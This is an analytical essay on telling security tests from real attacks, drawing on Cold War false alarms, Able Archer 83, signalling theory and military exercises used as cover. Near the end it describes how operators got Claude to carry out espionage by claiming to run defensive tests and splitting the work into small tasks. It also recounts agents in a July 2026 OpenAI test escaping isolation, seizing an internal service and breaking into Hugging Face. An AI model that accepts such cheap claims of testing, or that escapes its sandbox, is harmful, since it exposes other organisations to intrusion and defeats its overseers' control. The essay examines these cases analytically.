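The Soviets wanted a computer to weigh military, political and economic factors. Their model assigned weights to 40,000 of them and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power would be down to 45% of American power. It is unclear how much anyone relied on the model. In October 1983 the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made, and the list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986.

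*End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) summarises later testimony about how the stations responded from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The London officers ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent some reports that Gordievsky later thought may have fed the fear of war, though he never believed in the threat himself. Stations had a reason to report signs of attack, because a station that found none seemed not to be looking. A report that a station would send whether or not an attack was coming is not evidence of an attack, but Moscow could easily mistake reports prompted by its own requests for such evidence.

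### The alert in East Germany

On 5 November 1983 Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes, which would mean at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron was loading weapons it had never actually loaded before.

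Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was insufficient. American bases were simulating an alert for the exercise, so a real alert would have been hard to tell from the simulated one. The exercise ended on 11 November, and the Soviet aircraft went back to normal.

In December, Perroots learned that the Soviet air army in Poland had also been on alert and had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow had expected NATO to attack from the stage of alert that the exercise had reached. Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. People credit him with calming the situation, but he might have made it worse if he had been better informed.

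The Soviet alert looks more like a precaution for a known date than a panicked reaction. The order went out on the evening of 2 November, and according to Perroots, the exercise began the next morning. Soviet commanders had known for months that it was coming.

### How close was it?

Historians still argue over whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. The strongest official support for a near miss comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House panel. In 1989, after a complaint from Perroots, the Board examined the American intelligence files and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In its February 1990 report, the Board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or counter a strike launched under cover of Able Archer, and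 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

Jones and colleagues, whose organisation fought for 12 years to get the report released, regard it as the best evidence that the danger was real. The report lists at least 36 Soviet intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to their units, and a halt to almost all other flying from 4 to 10 November. In 2021 the State Department published Perroots's letter and the CIA's reply. CIA officials called the Soviet alert worrisome and conceded that another officer in Perroots's place might have recommended an American alert, with serious consequences.

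Miles objects that most of this evidence shows only that American officials believed the Soviets were afraid, not that the Soviets were. He searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found no sign that their leaders considered either a surprise attack under cover of the exercise or a first strike of their own. By his account, RYaN was still a research project, and Gordievsky is the only source for a link between it and Able Archer. Russian memoirs do not mention the exercise, though one would expect them to if that had been the most dangerous week of the decade. When the Perroots letter appeared, Miles complained in War on the Rocks (2021) that people who believed there had been a near miss were focusing on one passage of it.

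The historian Mark Kramer, drawing on Eastern sources, also rejects the idea of a crisis. Gordon Barrass, who served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, takes Soviet anxiety seriously but does not think it brought the world to the edge of war. According to Miles, Barrass has said that the committee's report, which is still secret, is less alarmist than the American one.

The memoirs' omission of Able Archer is weaker evidence against Soviet alarm than it seems. Soviet officers generally knew the manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev could not remember Able Archer, but he told an interviewer in 1990 that Autumn Forge was among NATO's most dangerous exercises. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was governing from a hospital bed, where nobody kept Politburo minutes. Eight days after the exercise, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's manoeuvres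 were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for war. He may have been sincere, or this may have been propaganda against the American missiles arriving in Europe that month, although a confidential article for Soviet officers repeated the claim the following February.

Soviet officers' recollections fall between the two camps. Akhromeyev and two of his staff felt no immediate threat of war. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who worked in the headquarters of the missile forces, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the missiles went on combat alert and the commanders were nervous. They knew that NATO was holding an exercise but could not entirely rule out a strike. An official in the Central Committee's defence department remembered the early 1980s as a pre-war period.

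The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. The National Security Archive, which published the documents on Soviet fear, says there is no evidence that a launch was imminent, and Miles does not deny that Moscow was tense. Soviet forces clearly went on an unusual alert, but there is little evidence that their leaders expected an attack. The dispute is hard to settle because the greatest danger may have lain in something Minter did not do. If he had put his real aircraft on alert, the Soviet officers who could not quite rule out an attack would have seen one more sign of it.

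### An error that nobody stopped

In April 1983, the US Navy held an exercise in the North Pacific with three carrier groups and about 40 ships. During the exercise, Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on the island of Zeleny. The State Department rejected Moscow's protest, although the Joint Chiefs' staff thought the aircraft probably had crossed the island chain. Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that entered Soviet airspace again.

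On 1 September a Korean airliner strayed over Soviet territory. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying nearby, and Soviet controllers mistook the airliner for another reconnaissance aircraft. A fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. According to a history by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, the mood since April had made it unthinkable to leave such an intrusion unanswered. The KGB's foreign intelligence chief told his East German ally that the Soviets would not have fired had they known it was a passenger plane, but that all the signs had suggested it was not.

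The exercise contributed to the mistake indirectly by helping to lower the threshold for shooting. An innocent airliner, which was not a test, then met that threshold. Reagan's officials insisted that the Soviets could not have confused the two aircraft, but the agency's history concludes that they were wrong.

### Do expectations explain the mistakes?

The political scientist Robert Jervis offered the best-known theory of such errors in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and a later book. He argued that people fit ambiguous information into what they already believe. He did not think this foolish, because nobody can make sense of the world without expectations. He also argued that people see the other side's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, and overlook accidents, confusion and quarrels between offices. People who know their own intentions are peaceful, he added, tend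 to assume the other side knows it too.

The first claim fits the operators of 1962, who had spent the week of the missile crisis thinking about missiles from Cuba, and the controllers who thought they saw a spy plane in September 1983. It fits Petrov and the officers of June 1980 less well, because their procedures primed them to expect an attack and they still decided there was none. The theory could still hold if they expected false alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had judged each time that there was no attack. But a theory that explains belief by one expectation and disbelief by another is hard to refute unless it predicts beforehand which expectation will prevail.

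Expecting a false alarm is also dangerous, because people who expect one can miss a real attack. In November 1983, American analysts took a week to notice that Soviet aircraft in central Europe had stopped flying. The first quiet days ran into a weekend and then a Soviet holiday, so each had an innocent explanation.

Jervis's second claim fits RYaN, whose designers hoped to find one hidden plan behind blood drives, car parks and cattle. It also fits early US estimates, which treated signs of Soviet fear as a ploy to slow the American arms build-up, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1983 Military Drill That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War With the Soviets* recounts. Some officials even suspected that the British were passing on the warnings to make Reagan soften his speeches. In June 1980, though, the officers recognised the chip's numbers as an accident because they could see no plan in them. Afterwards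 Hart and Goldwater worried that staff busy tracing such errors might fail to deal with a real attack that began with stray data.

The third claim has the best support. The 1990 Board called it an "especially grave error" to assume that because the Americans knew the United States would not start a war, the Soviets knew it too. Perroots wrote that decision-makers found it hard to believe that such a "benign" exercise could alarm anyone. The 1979 reply to Brezhnev made the same mistake by treating his concern as an insult to American competence.

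### What the surviving cases leave out

Whenever the people on watch recognised a false alarm in time, they relied on evidence other than the faulty signal. The sensors detected no missiles in 1979 and 1980, Petrov's radars detected nothing, and in 1995 the rocket flew in the wrong direction for an attack. More data from the faulty source would not have helped. The tests did the most damage where they shared something with the real system, such as a computer in 1979, a message format in 1980 and the sequence of alert messages in 1983.

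Crews were able to reverse the steps they had taken by shutting down the engines and landing the aircraft, but an opponent can see such steps. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might read the American alert as preparation for an attack and raise their own alert level, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. Sagan argues that the same false warnings could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Except in 1962, the American warning-system failures described here happened when nobody thought war was imminent.

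The absence of nuclear war after many false alarms is only weak evidence that the safeguards were strong. If Brzezinski's seven alarms and the four threat assessment conferences had each carried an independent 10% risk of nuclear war, the probability that all eleven would end without one would still have been 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. Nobody has shown that the risk was that high, but the record cannot rule it out. Historians would also be likely to find no nuclear war in the record even if the risk had been high, because such a war might have left no historians. The Korean airliner shows how such a mistake can end when the weapon is too small to kill everyone who could investigate it.

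Many smaller errors went unrecorded. Before June 1980, NORAD did not log false messages from its own computers and could only estimate that they occurred two or three times a year. Governments can also withdraw published records. The National Security Archive reports that in 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's letter, from its official history. The department cited a court ruling that the government did not have to release the original letter.

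## Why is it not enough to announce that something is a test?

Announcing every test beforehand would be the simplest remedy for these mistakes, but how far a reader can trust an announcement depends on how hard it would be for a liar to make. Norway's announcement in 1995 was true, and it would have spared the Russian radar crews some alarm if somebody had passed it on to them. But a thief in the clerk's session can also leave a note that describes the session as an authorised test, and writing it takes a few seconds.

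### When free messages help

Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for a message that is free to send, whether or not it is true. Such messages can still be useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The more similar their interests, the more informative the report can be.

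Suppose a red team knows how risky its next test is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The head of security wants precautions that match the risk, but the red team finds precautions a nuisance and wants them 10 points weaker. If the head of security believed exact figures, the team would report 10 points too low, so the head of security can't rely on exact figures. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the gap between the precautions they want and the ones they get, two messages can work, "low" for risks up to 70 and "high" for anything above. The head of security responds to "low" with precautions of 35 and to "high" with 85. A team whose test has a risk of 70 wants precautions of 60, which is equally far from both, so no team gains by lying. Up to five messages would work if the team wanted precautions only 2 points weaker, but if it wanted them 25 points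 weaker, no set of messages would tell the head of security anything about the risk.

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* describe two extremes. If both parties always want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. If one party's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver can learn nothing from the message. A bank's interests are close to its red team's and almost opposite to a thief's. An agent reading a note that announces a test does not know whether a red team or a thief sent it, and a thief will copy whatever wording works for red teams.

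Messages that take no effort or resources to send can inform even rivals if sending them is risky. Robert Trager, a political scientist, argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that threatening another government over one issue may damage the whole relationship. A government that cares little about the issue therefore has a reason not to pretend that it cares a lot.

Defenders can create a similar risk by checking. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are claims that the receiver can verify, where a sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. Suppose a thief gains 10 if the agent believes the note, but loses 15 if the agent calls the head of security and learns that it is false. If the agent checks a share q of such notes, lying brings the thief

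10(1 − q) − 15q = 10 − 25q

on average, which is negative once q is above 40%. An honest red team loses little from the call, so the agent can make the notes worth reading without checking all of them.

### Signals, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished *signals* from *indices*. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes signals as statements of intention that take an actor little effort to make. Indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too hard to fake, or too closely tied to what the actor is. The note in the clerk's session is a signal. What the intruder does on finding a customer database that the test contract puts off limits is closer to an index, since a thief probably came for the database. But thieves can learn what reassures the agent, just as they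 can learn its threshold, and leave the database alone for a while.

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence worked out that an act can reveal something its performer would like to hide only if it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality in question. In the standard example, a degree can impress an employer even if the graduate learned nothing useful, provided that less able people would have found it too hard to get. A seller can also accept terms that depend on what the buyer finds out later, such as a warranty, which costs the maker of good cars little but could ruin the maker of bad ones.

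In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) applied both ideas to governments. Leaders can *sink costs* by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking. A tester sinks costs when it gives up surprise, and ties its hands when it signs a contract with penalties for leaving the agreed scope. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

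Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilisation both costs a government money and improves its chances in a war. Once the model includes both effects, a government can benefit from bluffing. Moving an army to a border for an exercise is expensive, but the expense is poor evidence of peaceful intentions when the army would have to go to the same place for an invasion.

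### What an honest notice has to cost

A notice that something is a test is reliable only if sending it is worthwhile for a tester but not for an attacker. Suppose a tester gains 2 units if the defenders believe the notice, because nobody disconnects its machines or calls the police. An attacker gains 10, because the defenders leave it alone while it steals. If anyone can send the notice without effort or penalty, both will send it, so an agent that put the chance of an attack at 1% before reading it should still put it at 1% afterwards.

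Charging everyone the same fee to send the notice makes the problem worse. A fee of 5 is more than the tester would pay but less than the attacker would, so only attackers send the notice. Sending it has to cost the attacker more than the tester, as in Spence's example of the degree.

A notice that names the target and the hours can hurt an attacker much more than a tester. The tester's payoff falls by only 1, because the defenders will be a little more alert than usual and the results a little less realistic. An attacker who gives the same notice loses 12 from the lost surprise, because the defenders will back up the target, watch it during those hours and not assume that activity elsewhere is part of the test.

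| Message | Tester's net gain | Attacker's net gain | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free note | 2 | 10 | Both |
| Note with a fee of 5 | −3 | 5 | Attackers only |
| Notice naming target and hours | 1 | −2 | Testers only |

The figure of 12 depends on how much the attacker needs surprise. If the defenders can do little with the warning, surprise may be worth only 6 to the attacker, who then gains 4 by sending the notice. An attacker with a bigger prize, say 15, is still 3 ahead after losing surprise worth 12, so a notice that is good enough for a mail server may not be good enough for a payment system. An imperfect notice can still be useful. If it deters nine in ten attackers and all testers send it, the odds that an episode with a notice is an attack fall from 1:99 to 1:990.

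An attacker can also exploit the announcement of a real test. Anyone who learns that a red team will be working on a certain server on Tuesday night can break into it then, without having to fake an announcement. The defenders should therefore keep watching during an announced test, and the firm should tell few people about the test.

### How secret tests undo the solution

All this assumes that the tester wants to be believed, but the secret tests at European banks depend on surprise. Suppose advance notice would reduce the value of what the test could reveal by 5 units. Sending a notice would then lose the tester 6 units in all and gain it 2, so the tester stays silent, as does the attacker. Silence therefore doesn't help the defenders tell a test from an attack, and if a notice arrives, they have good reason to distrust it, because an honest tester would not have sent one.

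Secret tests also make it harder to recognise attacks that have nothing to do with them. In the running example, 99 of every 100 suspicious episodes are tests. If all the tests are secret, an unannounced episode has a 1% chance of being an attack. Suppose instead that the company announces 90 of the 99 tests, with a notice that attackers would have too much to lose by sending. The ten unannounced episodes are then nine secret tests and one attack, so the chance is 10%. That is just above the 9% threshold at which the agent should isolate a machine, so it can do so without waiting for further evidence.

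If a company wants the lack of an announcement to be evidence that an attack is real, it therefore has to run few secret tests. This should be possible, because the large tests that European law requires come only every few years. The company can also tell a few people about each test, as banks do with their control teams, and let the agent ask them. Or it can give the agent a signed notice that the agent can verify.

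### When both sides are peaceful

Two parties can also alarm each other when neither is planning an attack. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) returns to Jervis's account of the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. As a result, states that want only security can end up in an arms race or a war.

Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition matters most for tests. If the preparations look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and a state that prepares to attack gives itself away. If they look the same, the neighbours have to guess what a state intends, and the danger is greatest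 when whoever strikes first also has the advantage. NATO's staff in Able Archer 83 and the Soviet regiments that armed their aircraft that week were both doing things that a side planning a first strike would also have done.

A defender agent that disconnects one of its own company's machines threatens nobody. If it scans the computer that the clerk's session came from, it may learn who is behind the session, but whoever guards that computer sees someone looking for a way in. By Jervis's reasoning, agents that act only inside their own networks should coexist more easily.

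In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy parties who fear each other can reassure each other with costly signals if they are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy parties are. Such a signal must be too dangerous for an aggressor to want to send, yet safe enough for a peaceful state to survive if the other side exploits it. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced in 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men.

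*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. But the participants played for small stakes, and governments have much more to lose. A state that fears destruction may not dare to take the reassuring step.

### Exercises as cover for an attack

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the day before Egypt's annual autumn manoeuvres were due to end. Egypt had announced the manoeuvres long in advance. Its units moved up to the Suez Canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden behind a sand rampart. On 4 October the government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 soldiers. This looked like a costly signal, but Egypt could spare the men, since it sent more than 100,000 across the canal in the following days. Platoon commanders learned of the war only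 six hours before it began. Until then most of the soldiers believed they were on an exercise and behaved accordingly, so an observer looking for indices of an exercise would have found genuine ones.

American intelligence had received warnings. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012), a study by a CIA historian, describes a mid-September report that Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation in which forces would move "under the guise of training". A report on 29 September described a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. The analysts debated such reports but still concluded that there would be no attack. Penney thinks it was reasonable to take the movements for an exercise, since both armies had held similar drills in earlier years and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been threatening war for two years without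 starting one. In May, Israel had called up reservists at great expense in response to similar activity, and no attack had followed.

Once analysts had accepted the exercise as an explanation, they could make contrary evidence fit it. In an assessment quoted by WMRA (2013), an American public radio station, the CIA conceded that the exercise might be larger and "more realistic than previous exercises", but saw no preparations for an offensive. Tablet, an online magazine, quotes a presidential briefing that said Egypt's air force might be on alert as a precaution against an Israeli reaction to the exercise.

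The National Security Agency disagreed and, according to Keeley's *NSA Was Right* (2023), was certain that Egypt would attack. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), argues that personal biases and the interests and habits of organisations influence which signals observers find credible. She focuses mainly on differences between political leaders and their intelligence services, but similar causes may explain the two agencies' disagreement in 1973. A costly signal can therefore fail because the receiver is paying attention to other evidence.

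The Russian case is better documented in public. In February 2022 Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Allied Resolve in Belarus, which borders Ukraine to the north. On 8 February the Kremlin's spokesman promised that the Russian soldiers would go home afterwards, The Moscow Times reported in *Kremlin Says Russian Troops Will Return after Belarus Drills* (2022). A week later Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to their bases. The ruble and Russian share prices jumped immediately, according to Meduza's *Russia announces withdrawal of some troops from Ukraine border after military drills* (2022), so at least some investors took the announcement seriously.

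Belarus offered a good deal of openness about the exercise. Its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) lists briefings for military attachés, three press tours, more than 150 accredited media representatives and an invitation to Lithuanian and Latvian observers. It also maintains that the exercise was too small to require formal notice. But the Baltic states wanted different information. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022) records that on 16 February, at a meeting Russia did not attend, Lithuania asked how many troops were taking part, what major weapons they had and on what date the Russians would return to their normal bases. Lithuania pointed out that states have to give notice of any activity involving at least 9,000 troops, and that a Belarusian general had said almost the whole Belarusian army would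 take part.

The Baltic diplomats were asking for notice that distinguishes testers from attackers. A peaceful government would have lost little by disclosing troop numbers and a return date, but those details would have helped others see an invasion coming. An invader loses almost nothing by holding press tours. On the same day, OSW's *Russia mock de-escalation around Ukraine* (2022), an analysis by a research institute in Warsaw, concluded that only the movements of the Russian units after 20 February, when the exercise was due to end, would show what Moscow intended. Most of the other manoeuvres in Russia's western and southern military districts were unannounced readiness tests, with no public end date to hold Russia to.

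The exercise ended on 20 February, but the troops stayed. *Before the Invasion* (2022), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that NATO put their number at 30,000 and that the two presidents justified the extension by the tense security situation. Russia invaded Ukraine four days later. The promise of 8 February did not stop it, because the embarrassment of breaking a promise was trivial beside the consequences of the war. Russia also had little surprise left to lose, since it had gathered more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and Western governments had been warning openly of an invasion. Unlike Egypt, which needed its enemy to believe in the exercise, Russia could go ahead even though many governments did not believe its claim to be holding one.

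### Telling an AI agent that it is only a test

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

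Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuading Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Claude therefore treated the real attack it was carrying out as a test. Anthropic calls the role-play the key, but the operators used both methods together, and the case does not show how far either would have got them alone.

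The operators' claim that they were running a test was cheap talk. An honest security firm would have typed much the same sentences, and the operators gave up nothing by typing them. Their later actions were more revealing. They attacked many organisations in several countries at once, had Claude create a hidden account for later access and had it sort the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. A single Claude session working on one small task had access to little of this evidence. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. That duration was an index of the operators' intent, but it took time to emerge.

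### A true label that failed

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's state emergency agency mistakenly warned the public that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the agency began an unannounced drill by calling the officers on duty and pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command. He played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but otherwise used the script for a real alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

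Three officers heard the call over a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal said later that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software showed the same confirmation prompt it would have shown for a test, and he clicked "yes". His colleagues knew it was a drill but learned what he had done only when a phone in the room sounded the alarm. The correction reached the public's phones 38 minutes after the alert.

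The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley left open whether he had really believed a missile was coming. The final report accepted that he had, as quoted in Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The caller and the officers wanted the same thing, so in theory an announcement alone should have been enough. It failed because the drill used the sentence "this is not a drill", which was meant to distinguish the real script from a drill. Once drills include that sentence, hearing it is no longer evidence that an alert is real. The FCC recommended leaving it out of drills, according to KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

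The false alert also made later warnings less believable. Lisa Fowlkes, who headed the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018) that this "cry of 'wolf'" could be dangerous in a real emergency. Hawaii's emergency management agency stopped its missile drills while it investigated, decided to tell supervisors about all future drills, and began requiring two officers to approve every alert and test.

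### Can costs bind an agent that can be copied?

The theory of costly signals is about people, firms and states, which mostly bear the consequences of their actions. An operator can run a thousand copies of an AI agent, delete one caught lying and start another within seconds. How far the theory applies to such agents is mostly a matter of argument, and the answer differs for reputation, sunk costs and punishment.

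Reputation looks like the weakest safeguard against lying. Suppose a lie gains the liar 10 but ruins a good name worth 30 in future dealings. The liar ends up worse off, unless it can get a new name for 1, in which case it comes out 9 ahead. Defenders can respond by distrusting all new names, so that a liar has to spend months building another record. This would work against AI agents as it does against people, but it also shuts out honest newcomers.

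Copying could also make reputation more useful. If defenders know that they are dealing with copies of one model, a lie by one copy is evidence about the others. The model's developer can also test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a diplomat. But an honest agent can pass on its operator's lie. If one of the targets in the 2025 campaign had asked Claude what it was doing, it might have sincerely answered that it was running an authorised test. Even a perfect record of honesty on Claude's part would not have helped the target, which needed to know whether the operators were telling the truth.

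When the sender may be an agent, a signal that makes it give something up is more reliable than one that only takes effort. A notice that reveals the target and the hours removes the attack's surprise, whether a person or the thousandth copy of an agent sent it. A cash deposit is also a real loss to whoever paid it. But a twenty-page application that might discourage a lazy human impostor is something an agent can fill in at once. Agents can also send notices in bulk. An attacker that announces tests of every server at every hour gives away nothing, because the defenders cannot watch everything. The defenders would therefore have to limit how many notices one party can have open.

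Punishment deters only those who consider it when deciding what to do. Deleting an agent that has finished its task may not matter to the agent and may matter little to its operator. The developer can retrain the model, but that changes future copies and does not punish the operator who misled it. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts as it found them, but a state-sponsored group can presumably get new ones. A commercial red team, however, has clients and contracts to lose and can be sued. The threat of punishment can therefore make a notice from such a firm believable, even when a disposable agent delivers it, if the defenders can confirm that the firm sent it.

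## What does a network's defender see when someone else's test reaches it?

An honest notice helps only the people who receive it, and a test can reach people nobody thought to notify. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff recognised that it was a break-in, but for about a week they did not know who was behind it or what the intruder wanted. Governments have had the same difficulty with intruders in their networks since at least the 1990s.

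### Why the technique shows before the purpose

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) applies the security dilemma to hacking. He argues that two states that mean each other no harm but distrust each other will often think it prudent to break into each other's networks.

One reason is that cyber weapons need preparation inside the target. An army can build a missile before choosing its target, but hackers usually have to get into a particular network, study it and sometimes rehearse on a copy before they can do serious damage, and what they build is hard to use anywhere else. A government that only wants the option of shutting down a rival's power grid in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

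Governments also break into other networks to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) dealt with a Chinese hacking group it called Byzantine Candor. The agency's defenders asked its hackers for help, and the hackers got into five of the computers the group worked from, where they found its tools and information about its future targets. The purpose was defensive, but a Chinese administrator who discovered the Americans would have found foreign spies in a position to do damage. Buchanan points out that the attacks that erased computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

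A test looks much like a real attack at first, because red teams, spies and saboteurs all start by finding a way in, working out where they are and gaining more access. Their aims mostly become clear at the end, when spies copy documents, saboteurs plant something to use later and red teams write a report for their client. A competent defender throws intruders out before then, and so may never learn why they broke in.

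Defenders also can't reliably infer purpose from damage. Syria lost its internet connection one day in 2012, and Buchanan told Defense One (2017) that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden attributed the outage to a mistake by someone trying to spy. By that account, a Syrian official who saw the outage and concluded it was an attack would have misjudged the intent.

Buchanan expects officials with so little information to be swayed by how much they trust the suspected state, how important the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. They held most of these views before the intrusion began. He also grants that all governments spy and all of them know it, so discovering an intrusion need not cause a crisis. One of the best-documented early scares ended without one.

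### Solar Sunrise and a fake login page

Between 1 and 26 February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US Defense Department systems, in a case that investigators named Solar Sunrise. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. According to the National Security Archive, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf at the time, during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. The intruders reached logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to move its forces. Some of their traffic came through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq, and officials asked whether Iraq was attacking them.

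It took about three weeks to find the intruders, who were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, taking guidance from an older teenager in Israel.

Both clues were weaker than they looked. Hackers relay their traffic through other people's computers, so the last stop is weak evidence of where they are, and these intruders had also passed through universities and a commercial internet provider. The dispute with Iraq had been building since the previous autumn, so a break-in during any of those months would have looked well timed. Officials had also recently practiced for the kind of attack they wrongly suspected. In 1997 an exercise called Eligible Receiver, which the participants had not known was coming, had confronted the government with a similar hypothetical assault on its networks.

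The Democratic National Committee had a similar scare twenty years later, and that time the cause was a test. In August 2018 the security company Lookout found a web page that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the Democratic Party's voter database. Russian intelligence officers had stolen party emails two years earlier using fake login pages, and the midterm elections were less than three months away. The committee reported the page to the FBI. By 23 August its security chief, Bob Lord, had announced that the page was part of a phishing test the committee had not authorised. The party's Michigan branch had arranged it.

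Lookout and the committee made no technical mistake, because the fake login page was convincing and a criminal's would have looked the same. The testers had permission from Michigan, but not from the organisation responsible for defending the database. Nobody at the committee knew about the test, so nobody there could clear up the matter with a phone call.

### How professional testers prevent this

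Professional testers start with written authorisation, which states who permits the test, its scope and its dates. It is valid only for systems the signer has authority over. The Michigan party could permit a test of its own staff, but not on behalf of the national committee.

The next safeguard is the control team. Under the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework, it includes people who would be alerted under the firm's own alarm procedures. When the blue team, which hasn't been told about the test, reports an intruder to its superiors, the report reaches someone who can find out whether the intruder is the red team. That person can let the blue team carry on without telling it anything, and step in before it calls the police or disconnects the payment system.

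Deconfliction of this kind depends on good records. Suppose the blue team reports that someone logged in as the accounts clerk at 2:30 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. The control team checks the red team's log for the same time, account and address. If all three match, the session belongs to the test. If the red team used a different address that night, the bank also has a real intruder, and the control team should say so at once and probably suspend the test. Confirming only that a test is under way would not distinguish the two cases.

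The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes part of this practice a legal requirement. Supervisors must approve the scope of the large tests it requires, so somebody outside the firm also knows about the test. The firm must control the risk of harm to itself, its counterparties and the wider financial sector, and must make sure that any supplier whose systems are in scope takes part. The testers need insurance that covers their own misconduct and negligence.

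These arrangements work well for insiders, who know whom to ask. If a test accidentally reaches an outsider, that person has no control team to call and may not know that a test is under way.

### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to find out what they could do. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, took part in the break-in. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, did most of it.

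| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue. | |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service. Staff discover that agents have taken it over, close the gap and resume testing. | |
| 8–10 July | Agents get onto the internet by another route and look for material about their test. | Agents start using the site and find working credentials of its users. |
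| 11–13 July | | Agents break into the production systems. Staff lock them out on the 13th. |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder has touched OpenAI's data. | |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation. | |
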